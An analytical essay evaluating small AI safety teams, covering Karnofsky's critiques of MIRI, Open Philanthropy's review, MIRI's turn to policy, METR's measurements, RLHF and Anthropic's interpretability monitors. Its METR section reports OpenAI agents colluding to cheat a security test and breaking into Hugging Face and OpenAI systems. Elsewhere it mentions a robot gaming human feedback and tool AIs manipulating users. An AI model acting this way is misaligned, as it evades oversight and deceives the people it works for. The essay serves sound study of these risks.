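A group can predict AI progress well without making AI any safer. A commenter in the online discussion *The AI people have been right a lot* once expected AI to amount to nothing, but came to accept that the safety community had been right about its progress. The commenter wrote that whether the community had changed the *risk* was "a different debate". That debate is about both what particular teams have achieved and whether it makes sense to pay a few people outside the big institutions to work on AI safety at all.

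### Why have a separate team?

Supporters usually argue first that the problem is neglected. An eleventh person working on a problem adds 10% to the effort and may well find something important that nobody has tried, while one more person added to a thousand adds only 0.1%. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), could fairly say that people were doing little about the dangers of very capable AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes how the subject has since grown from the hobby of a few eccentrics into a respectable, well-funded field. A new team can still choose a neglected problem within that field, but it now has to specify the problem to make this argument.

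Some safety work may also have to come before the danger. Muehlhauser argued that the mathematics involved could take a long time, and that companies have strong reasons to build AI but weaker ones to consider its risks to everyone else. He also worried about a "computing overhang", in which the hardware for human-level AI exists long before the software. The world could then go from one such AI to 10 billion as fast as people can copy a program, even without an intelligence explosion.

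A small team can also be free of commercial pressure. *Outside View(s) and MIRI’s FAI Endgame* quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought a main purpose of such a team was to be able to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. A company with investors and rivals would find that harder.

Finally, unusual ideas may need a dedicated team to pursue them. Muehlhauser said that the Future of Humanity Institute had Oxford's credibility and published far more than his own institute, but that his staff could do research the mainstream found weird. Robin Hanson, a critic of Muehlhauser's institute, partly supports this argument. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that academics mainly choose topics that let them show how impressive they are, so they neglect others. He also credited safety researchers with pushing decision theory in new directions.

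These advantages come with drawbacks. A team that starts before the systems exist has nothing to test its theories on, and a team independent of universities and markets misses some useful criticism. Most people who know how to build AI work elsewhere. A team of people who already shared an unpopular belief can easily mistake their agreement for evidence that the belief is true.

### Karnofsky's three objections

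By 2012 people had repeatedly asked GiveWell, Holden Karnofsky's charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but he objected to the institute's plan and doubted its competence.

Karnofsky thought an AI with a carefully designed "Friendly" goal would still be extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if the institute switched on an AI that it had formally argued was safe, even if 100 brilliant experts had found no flaw in the argument. The argument might contain a mistake or correctly prove the wrong thing. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that nobody noticed until the AI had already made major changes. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

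Muehlhauser agreed that the problem might be too hard for even the best researchers, but he thought not trying would be worse. Yudkowsky replied that a proof was meant to show that the AI would keep its goals while rewriting itself, and that he had never expected it to guarantee safety. The harder job, he said, was choosing the right thing to prove. He also asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that 100 careful people would miss something, since human values are complicated but not infinitely so.

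AI companies have not tried to prove their models safe. They release a model, see what goes wrong and train the next one to do better, which gives them the feedback that Karnofsky thought essential. But this approach works only while people can still correct the AI. If a future system became too powerful to correct, its developers would be taking much the same risk, probably without even a proof that it was safe.

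Wei Dai, whose warning about faulty proofs Karnofsky had quoted, later made a similar argument against having a small team build the AI itself. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Dai argues that such a team could never be confident it had found every hidden problem, so it would either never launch its AI, which would make the plan pointless, or launch recklessly. One participant replied that a large international project would probably overlook problems too, so Dai had to show that some alternative was better. Dai's alternative was to delay AI and first find ways to make people more intelligent. Another participant thought the institute had behaved much as Shulman predicted, by concluding after some years of confidential research that its approach would not work and changing course.

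Karnofsky's best-known objection was about tools and agents. Google Maps is a tool in his sense, because it works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. He argued that programmers can nearly always replace the instruction to act with an instruction to report, so people should expect even very capable AI to work as a tool. He thought the institute was encouraging a more dangerous kind of AI by planning for agents. A powerful tool might even help researchers so much with safety that they no longer needed their earlier theories.

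Yudkowsky replied that tools have hidden dangers too. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people may be unable to check the answer. If programmers then require plans that people find understandable, the AI may choose its explanations for their effect on the user. He thought making a tool safe would take much the same skills as making an agent safe. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* adds that an AI limited to answering questions might manipulate people into asking easy ones.

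Muehlhauser pointed out that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this objection and thought that a team willing to release a dangerous agent to gain power would probably ignore safety theory too, so the world would need security measures to stop it.

In *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (April 2023), West asked who had been right. One reader thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side expected but hardly acted as an agent. Another promised to admit a serious mistake if the best systems were still "basically autocomplete" five years later. Agents arrived well within that time. Developers built them on the same line of language models, as the AI policy researcher Helen Toner explained in *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*. By August 2026, OpenAI's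 agents were working more hours than its researchers.

Karnofsky was right that the same model can either suggest an action or carry it out, but he was wrong about what people would want. Companies want AI to do the work, and having a person approve every step would slow it down. He had also expected people to be able to see how an AI reached its answers. By 2016, when he wrote Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he accepted that modern learning methods make this very hard and that agents might be easier to build than tools.

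He also objected that the institute was preparing for too specific a scenario. He expected specialised AI to change the world so much that early safety theory would become useless, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the computer existed. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. Programmers judged the intelligence of Apple's assistant Siri by its helpfulness, so good behaviour might come with ability.

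Muehlhauser answered that a safety team was meant to develop experts who could recognise which research would stay relevant whatever kind of AI arrived. He also argued that the case for such experts held even without a fast takeoff, as long as machines would eventually do most tasks, would not necessarily do what people wanted, and could be made safer by research.

Karnofsky was largely right about the details of the theory, but his 90% was far too high. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety researchers, Jamie Bernardi pointed out that the leading systems get their power from huge amounts of training data. They are not the ideal reasoners that early theorists imagined. But the distinction between a capable AI and a well-behaved one still matters a great deal. The OpenAI agents that broke into the company's research systems in July 2026 were clearly capable, but they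 were not doing what the company wanted.

### Testing the organisation

Karnofsky thought that the institute's mission was too new to judge by past results, so he looked for signs of general competence. The table gives his criticisms and Muehlhauser's replies:

| Test | What Karnofsky found | Muehlhauser's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsements | Well-known supporters such as Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil had not publicly endorsed the institute's specific views | Generally true, but the institute hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements |
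| Feedback loops | The institute set few measurable goals and passed up chances to test itself, for example by making a commercial product | A product would distract from the mission, but the institute should test itself where it could |
| Superior rationality | Staff and supporters seemed to think they reasoned better than other people, but had no achievements to show it | Rationality predicts success only weakly; staff were more rational than most people but had often overestimated themselves |
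| Output | Staff published little and spent much of their time on LessWrong, rationality training and popular writing | The institute needed money and interested people before it could form a research team |
| Financial control | The institute lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget | The institute had won judgments against two former employees and tightened its controls |

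Muehlhauser had read a draft and said he generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially those about the institute's past competence, or incorrect but not answered in its published arguments. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour, because an organisation that admits its faults is more likely to correct them.

Four years later Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he now took AI risk much more seriously. He had changed his mind most about endorsements. In 2012 he assumed that any important subject had experts, and that if they ignored the institute they must have strong objections. Then he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no particular objection but weren't interested, or didn't want to seem unserious. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom published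 *Superintelligence*, a book with a similar message, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem. Karnofsky concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise.

When experts don't endorse a team, that is strong evidence against its arguments if they have studied them and can explain what is wrong with them, but weak evidence if they have never looked at them.

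He also came to rely less on feedback loops. GiveWell staff had looked at 100 claimed successes in the history of philanthropy, and many seemed to have involved less trial and error than he expected. A list of successes leaves out projects that failed for lack of feedback, but he thought a few large foundations had succeeded too often for luck to explain.

His change of mind is better evidence about the problem than about the institute. He thought the institute was better run than in 2012, but in 2016 the organisation he led still had strong reservations about the institute's research. By then he also shared a house with a colleague who had many connections in the community, and he thought his changing social circle had influenced him a little.

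### A tiny chance of an enormous benefit

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute's weaknesses hardly mattered because its goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation. Muehlhauser had quoted Bostrom's conservative estimate that a catastrophe ending humanity's future would take more than 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) lives, mostly those of people not yet born. On that estimate, a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it is worth 10,000 lives.

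But anyone can justify anything this way by naming a large enough number. In Yudkowsky's thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people. However small a chance the victim gives the threat, the stranger can name a number so large that paying seems worthwhile. Yudkowsky wrote that he would rather question his grasp of rationality than pay.

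Karnofsky argued that people should combine a rough estimate with what they know about similar projects. Suppose charities typically do 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1. A calculation for a new charity gives 1,000 units per dollar, with a standard error of 1,000. If the spread among charities and the error in the calculation both follow bell curves, the calculation should get only about a millionth of the weight, and the combined estimate is 1.001. But this bell curve for charities practically rules out any that are a thousand times as good as the typical one. If a few such charities exist, the correction would be much smaller.

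Yudkowsky and Michael Vassar, another prominent figure at the institute, also rejected the argument from tiny chances. They thought people should support the institute only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. Karnofsky later found that its staff usually tried to show that the important scenarios were at least 1% or 10% likely.

However, the value of a donation depends on how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe, as well as on the size of the risk. Suppose the risk is 10%, and a team that spends $2 million a year for ten years removes a thousandth of it. The team then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. With 8 billion people alive, that saves an expected 800,000 lives, at $25 each. But this estimate assumes that the work helps, and nobody has measured how much it reduces the risk. If there is a 40% chance that the team instead raises the risk by the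 same amount, the expected benefit falls to 160,000 lives. Karnofsky thought that the institute's work would most likely have no effect, and that any effect it did have would be harmful.

He also rejected the idea that donors should support the institute because nobody else was doing the work, saying they could put the money aside until a better group appeared. Muehlhauser replied that it was probably easier to improve the institute than to start again, since it already had donors, staff and experience.

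### When the work should happen

Hanson thought most safety work should wait, because people will know more later and the resources they save now will still be available. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought AI safety was similar to nuclear power plant safety, where engineers need a detailed design to look for weaknesses.

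He made two exceptions. People would have to act beforehand if AI might take off suddenly in one place, but he thought such a takeoff unlikely. He also thought a few people should always be asking whether it is time to start, and that 100 were probably enough, perhaps even ten. He worried more about the many enthusiasts who talked about AI risk, because the public might stop listening after too many false alarms.

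The institute's supporters knew that timing was a weakness. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange in which one of them, Jaan Tallinn, suggested developing "tripwires" that would shut down an AI if it behaved abnormally. He admitted that their value was hard to judge because nobody knew when anyone would need them. Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue.

Hanson's principle is sensible, but in 2019 he applied it with a forecast that human-level AI was at least a century away. That forecast now looks wrong. Researchers have powerful systems whose failures they can study, so by Hanson's reasoning it is time for serious work. It is harder to say whether people started too early. Training researchers and building a field can take a decade or more, so a field that began only when capable systems appeared would have been late.

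The safety researcher Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work in *Big Picture AI Safety*, saying there were no highly capable general-purpose models to experiment on at the time. He thought the best work had since become entirely empirical. His defense answers the complaint that early theorists should have done experiments, but it doesn't show that their theories were useful.

The shift to experiments also affects where safety researchers should work, since the companies have the newest models. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025) that a frontier company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that governments could later require, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. A small outside team can't easily do these things, but its members can speak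 more freely than company employees, whose contracts limit what they may say about their employer. The case for an outside team today is therefore stronger if it tests and criticises the companies than if it tries to do the same research without their models.

### Funding and habits of argument

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the safety community itself by observing its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) reports that they found a close-knit community with its own jargon, which relies heavily on trust and reputation and has a lot of influence on policy for its size. They warned that its members might all come to think alike. *Epistemic Norms* proposes that researchers publish their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their systems, so that outsiders can check their claims.

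Funding can also narrow a field. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a guide for newcomers, names only four grant-makers. One is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so when Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk, he also changed what many researchers could get money for. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) argues that calls for technical proposals discourage other kinds of research before anyone applies. A computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A team independent of companies and universities may still depend on one funder's idea of good research.

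*Whose Safety?* (2026) cites Gebru and Torres (2024), who trace the safety movement to a group of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, and connect these to eugenics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also finds that effective altruism has strongly influenced the field. The origins of an idea can't show whether AI is dangerous, but they may help explain which harms a community overlooks. *Whose Safety?* also objects that AI companies write their safety frameworks internally, without democratic debate, which would be a fair concern whatever the movement's history.

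Many people inside the community share some of these worries. In the 17 interviews, held between March 2023 and February 2024, nine researchers criticised an overreliance on theoretical argument, eight thought the community was too insular, and four thought too many members deferred to a few leaders. These are minimum numbers, because not every subject came up in every interview. Adam Gleave, one of the 17, said the community had "quite possibly" been harmful for the world.

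Others partly defended its habits. They thought that publishing on forums was faster than going through journals and that jargon saved time among people who knew it, but also that forum posts were often of lower quality and that the jargon put newcomers off. MIRI attracted much of the criticism but could not respond, because no one there was available for an interview. Everyone who took part considered AI at least a possible threat to humanity's existence, so their disagreements provide little evidence of how the community treats people who reject that idea.

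How a team treats outside critics is more informative. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky both wrote Karnofsky long replies, and the institute changed some of the things he had criticised. But he was also a potential funder. Hanson, who had less to offer, said in 2019 that Yudkowsky and others had stopped engaging with critics once they had funding and recognition. He thought they were most eager to answer high-status people, even those who had made only an offhand remark.

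## Judging safety teams by their results

In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether to fund MIRI, but it couldn't tell whether MIRI's research was any good. It arranged an unusually thorough review of MIRI's recent work, published most of the reviewers' comments and explained where its own conclusions might be wrong. Anyone judging a small safety team can use the same method, and will probably run into the same difficulties.

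### Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months, all on agent foundations. Four dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to prove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated a distant digit of π should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even though the digit is already fixed. The other paper dealt with systems that reason about computations like their own, as an AI might have to do before it rewrote itself.

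Open Philanthropy divided the work among several people:

- Seven computer science professors and one graduate student, all anonymous, judged the mathematics in the four written papers.
- Two of four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) also read each of these papers and considered whether such work would make AI safer.
- Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda and why it might matter.
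- Dewey and Christiano reviewed the fifth result, which was still confidential.

Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The total output was comparable to one to three years' work by an "intelligent but unsupervised graduate student", and the advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 alone, though it did much besides write these papers. The selection of papers also favoured newer staff, because Open Philanthropy wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

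The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for safety. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is, roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Ten years later, the leading models are all products of deep learning and already do part of the research at the companies that build them, so deep learning now looks likely to produce transformative AI within that period.

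Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year. It made the grant partly to recognise MIRI's past influence, since the institute had written about alignment in depth as early as 2001 and had helped other researchers get started. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the time its staff had put into the review, and to allow for the possibility that the reviewers were wrong. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to what Open Philanthropy thought of the papers.

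### MIRI's predictions and reply

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published these predictions along with replies to the reviewers. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had given the following chances for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
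|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive work that few computer scientists could have done |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | One liked the general area but not the problems; the other was "not extremely impressed" |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning* | 35% | 57% | 8% | One could not confirm the main proof; the other thought it added very little |
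| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right about the general tone but wrong about the first paper, which won the most praise. He had also written that serious technical flaws would surprise him. The reviewer who could not confirm the proof listed several problems in it, but suspected they could be fixed with considerable effort. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague published clarifications.

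MIRI also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they would not have time to understand the purpose of the work. Suppose there was an 80% chance of lukewarm reviews if MIRI had made real progress and a 95% chance if it hadn't. Lukewarm reviews would then lower a 50% belief in MIRI's progress only to 46%. If MIRI was right, the review could provide only weak evidence against it, but a team that had achieved nothing could make the same prediction about its own reviews.

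Yudkowsky gave a more specific reason to distrust the reviewers' standards. He thought that the techniques eventually used in a safe AI would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think them obvious. He took hard-looking mathematics as a sign that MIRI was still confused. If he was right, the difficulty of obtaining a result is the wrong measure of its value. But a useful, simple idea should be easy for other people to adopt, so whether they use it is a fairer test than difficulty.

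In a comment on MIRI's 2016 fundraising post, one critic doubted that MIRI's work could be so hard to appreciate, given that several people involved in Open Philanthropy's review had worked with MIRI before. The critic bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that the next review would not be more favourable.

MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. But it argued that two of the unimpressive papers had led directly to a better result, logical induction. *Inductive Coherence* gave probabilities consistent with logic, so the chances of two incompatible claims never added up to more than 100%. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave probabilities learned from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simple methods for these two aims conflicted, but logical induction achieved both.

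In 2017 a highly regarded machine learning researcher gave logical induction a very positive review. Open Philanthropy then granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before, and the critic lost the bet. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the value of MIRI's research, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of turning out to be extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, because it had made more grants in the field by then.

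One expert's enthusiasm is real evidence, especially because Open Philanthropy had failed to find anyone comparable before. It would have been stronger evidence if Open Philanthropy had picked the expert before knowing what any of the candidates thought.

### Whether the advisers could judge a rival approach

MIRI pointed out that all four advisers had recently co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which proposed safety research on machine learning systems. Their agenda competed with MIRI's for money and recruits. One adviser's review even gave an improvement to a popular machine learning algorithm as an example of good research in the area.

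Soares thought the advisers disagreed with MIRI about how hard it is to make AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and about whether basic research could change the kind of AI that people build first. He did not accuse them of bias. Honest reviewers who disagree about these questions will rate the same theorem very differently, and reading it more closely won't resolve the difference.

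Rivalry probably did not determine the result. The outside reviewers, whom Open Philanthropy chose for their technical expertise, were also unimpressed by most of the mathematics. Christiano, who had his own approach and had thought about these subjects longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy also had some bias in MIRI's favour, since it listed shared values among its reasons for the grant.

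The outside reviewers mainly judged the mathematics. It was mostly Dewey and the advisers who judged that the agenda would do little for safety, and Open Philanthropy called that judgement particularly tentative. A better panel would have included someone outside MIRI who shared its pessimism about machine learning and someone who favoured neither approach. The advisers could also have written down in advance what result would change their minds.

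Events have supported the advisers' view of how powerful AI would arrive, but have not shown that AI built this way can be made safe. MIRI's leaders chose their research partly because they thought it couldn't be made safe.

### MIRI's change of strategy

Soares had set one target that outsiders could check. He wanted MIRI to develop, by 2020, a version of AIXI that was fully part of the world it acts on. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that has unlimited computing power and stands outside its world. Soares admitted that the target was very ambitious. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported some new theories of agents but no such version of AIXI.

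By then MIRI's main effort was a secret programme, begun in 2017, to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align than the usual methods for training neural networks. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed". He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, nearly four times its budget at the time of the review.

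MIRI deserves credit for admitting failure so plainly, which few organisations do. But its secrecy made the failure less useful to other researchers, who could not work out which of Soares's three explanations was right and so could not easily avoid the same mistake.

In 2023 MIRI began to put policy and public communication ahead of research. It explained in its 2024 strategy update that it had lost hope of anyone finding a technical solution in time, but that the public and policymakers had responded to warnings about AI better than it expected. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, dissented in a footnote because she thought MIRI was better suited to research in the medium to long term, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators and laboratories would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the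 public.

By late 2025 MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a team studying how governments could monitor AI chips and enforce a halt. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had become a bestseller, and MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress said it had influenced their thinking. MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's impact with confidence.

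MIRI's first fundraiser in six years raised $3.4 million, a little over half of its $6 million target. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) added that an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. By late 2026, MIRI was running a channel for AI news and writing memos for policymakers, including one on the Chinese government's statements about international cooperation.

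MIRI judges its own record harshly, writing that "our efforts failed to prevent the current emergency." But this judgment depends on MIRI's belief that human extinction is the default outcome. Someone who thinks the danger is real but smaller could fairly credit MIRI with helping to start a research field on a few million dollars a year.

The newer work is even harder to judge than the mathematics. A commenter on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post asked for concrete reasons why a rational donor should choose MIRI over similar organisations. Book sales and conversations with politicians show that people are listening. A government adopting part of MIRI's draft agreement would be better evidence, as would officials with no connection to MIRI citing its work as a reason for a decision.

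### METR's measurements and investigations

METR lists 25 technical staff, so it is still a small team, but outsiders can judge its work much more easily. It studies what AI agents can do and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known chart shows models' "time horizons". A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

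People with very different views of AI use this chart. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists cite it as evidence that human-level AI is close, worried people cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe, and executives have changed their strategies because AI might replace whole departments. The chart doesn't measure any of these things, because its tasks come only from programming and AI research.

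A popular measurement can still be a poor one. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that METR relied on a tiny, biased sample of its own peers. It acknowledges that METR was open about the first problem, but says it was less open about the second. METR also wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that models could already do almost all of its expanded set of tasks, so it would need to design longer ones.

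*Measuring is not enough anymore* asks whose decisions the chart improves. Its author could say from experience that the chart helps safety researchers plan their work, which is useful but much less than the chart's fame suggests. METR has also affected companies more directly. It developed an early version of the idea that developers should strengthen their safeguards as their models reach measured levels of ability, and it says many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

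Some of METR's results have been unwelcome to AI enthusiasts. Its *Why donate?* describes a randomised trial in which experienced programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A group that only wanted to make AI look powerful would have had little reason to run that trial.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents secretly worked together to cheat on a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, set out the terms:

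- They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment, but they used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.
- OpenAI decided which dates and questions they could cover. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to its own systems and its plans for preventing a repeat.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators could say whether it had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they said it had not.

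OpenAI first invited the outside investigators for two days. After they reported gaps in the data, it invited them back twice and gave them more data. With that access they produced a detailed account, published in the same week as OpenAI's own report, as Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) noted.

Wijk and colleagues also disclosed a non-financial conflict of interest. METR can't do this work unless companies give it access, and the investigators worried that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They admitted that this affected some of their judgement calls about drafting and redactions, but stood by their conclusions. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

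METR wants better terms for future investigations. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks investigators should be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. How often companies agree will show how much influence METR has when its requests are inconvenient.

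METR assessed Anthropic's research pace on much the same terms, getting access in return for limits on what it could publish. It also competes with the companies for staff. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, Barnes explains that METR needs people who understand the newest safety research, whom the companies also want to hire. A researcher who joins METR might otherwise have worked on safety inside a company, so counting METR's reports overstates its contribution.

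### Learning from human feedback

While MIRI worked on the theory of ideal agents, some of Open Philanthropy's advisers were trying to train existing systems to do what people want. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, described a method for goals that people can recognise but can't easily write down:

1. A person watches two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one.
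2. A second model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score. If the scores are *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). A lead of one point means a 73% chance, and a lead of two points means 88%.
3. The AI practises behaviour that earns high scores from the second model, while the person continues to compare clips.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", a 2017 paper co-authored by Dario Amodei, describes how researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons of video clips, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

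OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it later that year.

This was a great success by the plain definition of alignment. Models became much better at doing what users intended, and companies could train them to refuse dangerous requests. No other product of early safety research has been used as widely.

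Critics object that the method also turned language models into products people would pay for, which attracted investment and may have left less time to solve harder safety problems. It also rewards behaviour that *looks* good to the person judging it. The researchers saw this in 2017, when a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp it. People can spot that trick in a short clip, but they may miss a similar one in a thousand lines of code.

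Both the credit and the blame depend on how soon somebody else would have developed the method. Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. If another group would have developed it a year later, the safety researchers brought both the benefits and the harm forward by a year. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so guesses from a few months to several years seem defensible. The benefits and harms are also hard to separate, because ChatGPT both intensified the race to build better models and created the public interest that led MIRI to turn to policy.

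### Anthropic's interpretability group

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a neural network. Olah, another of the advisers from 2016, co-founded Anthropic and built up its interpretability group. The group can study the company's newest models and use its tools there.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of how a model works had proved difficult to reach, and that the group would now concentrate on safety work that could produce useful results within 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was using tools of this kind as the basis for monitors on models in use. The group did not consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

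MIRI and Anthropic's interpretability group both gave up a search for deep understanding, partly because they thought time was short. MIRI, which had no product to protect, turned to the public. The interpretability group had a company that could use its partial results immediately. The monitors built on those results are better evidence that the work is useful than a favourable review would be. But outsiders don't know how often the monitors catch problems that Anthropic would otherwise have missed, or how often they miss problems.

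Anthropic also decides what the group can publish and whether to act on its warnings. The admission that the original goal was too difficult is somewhat reassuring, because the company had little to gain from it. A stronger test would be a case in which the group's findings delayed a profitable release.

### A procedure for judging a team

1. List what the team has produced and what it cost. Ask qualified people who neither work with the team nor compete with it to judge the best items, and have the team predict their verdicts beforehand. Treat secret research as unknown, since it could be brilliant or worthless.
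2. Find out who uses the work, and give most weight to users who owe the team nothing or disagree with it. METR does very well here. There is little sign that AI companies use logical induction.
3. Estimate what would have happened without the team. Find out who else was working on the problem and how close they were, then write down a range of months or years by which the team brought the result forward. Also consider what its staff would have done instead.
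4. Look for harm, and ask the team's critics about it. A team can speed up dangerous technology, give false reassurance or put other people off the subject. In 2016 Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's undiplomatic style had often made mainstream researchers more dismissive of alignment, even though MIRI had done so much to publicise it.
5. Check the team's independence. Find out who pays, who controls access to the evidence and who can cut the final text. Moskovitz's gift was about 60% of the $16.3 million that MIRI raised from its fundraiser and the two large donations. METR takes no money from AI companies but depends on them for access. It helps to ask whether the team has ever published something that would annoy the people it depends on most.

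The five answers are more useful separately than added into a single score. A team with no independence can still invent a useful method, but its reassurances about its employer deserve little weight.

There is often good evidence of what a safety team produced and whether others used it, but estimating what would have happened without the team almost always ends in a guess. For MIRI, this guess matters more than anything in the reviews. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff, which suggests the field would have started later without them. But Good had raised the problem of control in 1965, and ChatGPT would have made many people think about it anyway. If MIRI brought serious work on alignment forward by five years, its record is excellent, whatever the reviewers thought of its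 theorems. If it brought the work forward by only a few months, donors gave a lot of money and got little beyond some interesting mathematics and a bestselling book.

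## Combining the evidence into an estimate

The sceptics and worried participants who argued about AI for eight weeks in 2023 barely changed their estimates. An outsider has to decide how to interpret estimates that are still so far apart, and how much to trust their own reading of the arguments. Philosophers call the simplest version of this problem "peer disagreement". A peer here is someone you think is as likely as you are to be right if the two of you disagree.

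### How far disagreement should move a person

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagined two friends who each calculate in their heads each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each friend should consider the two answers about equally likely.

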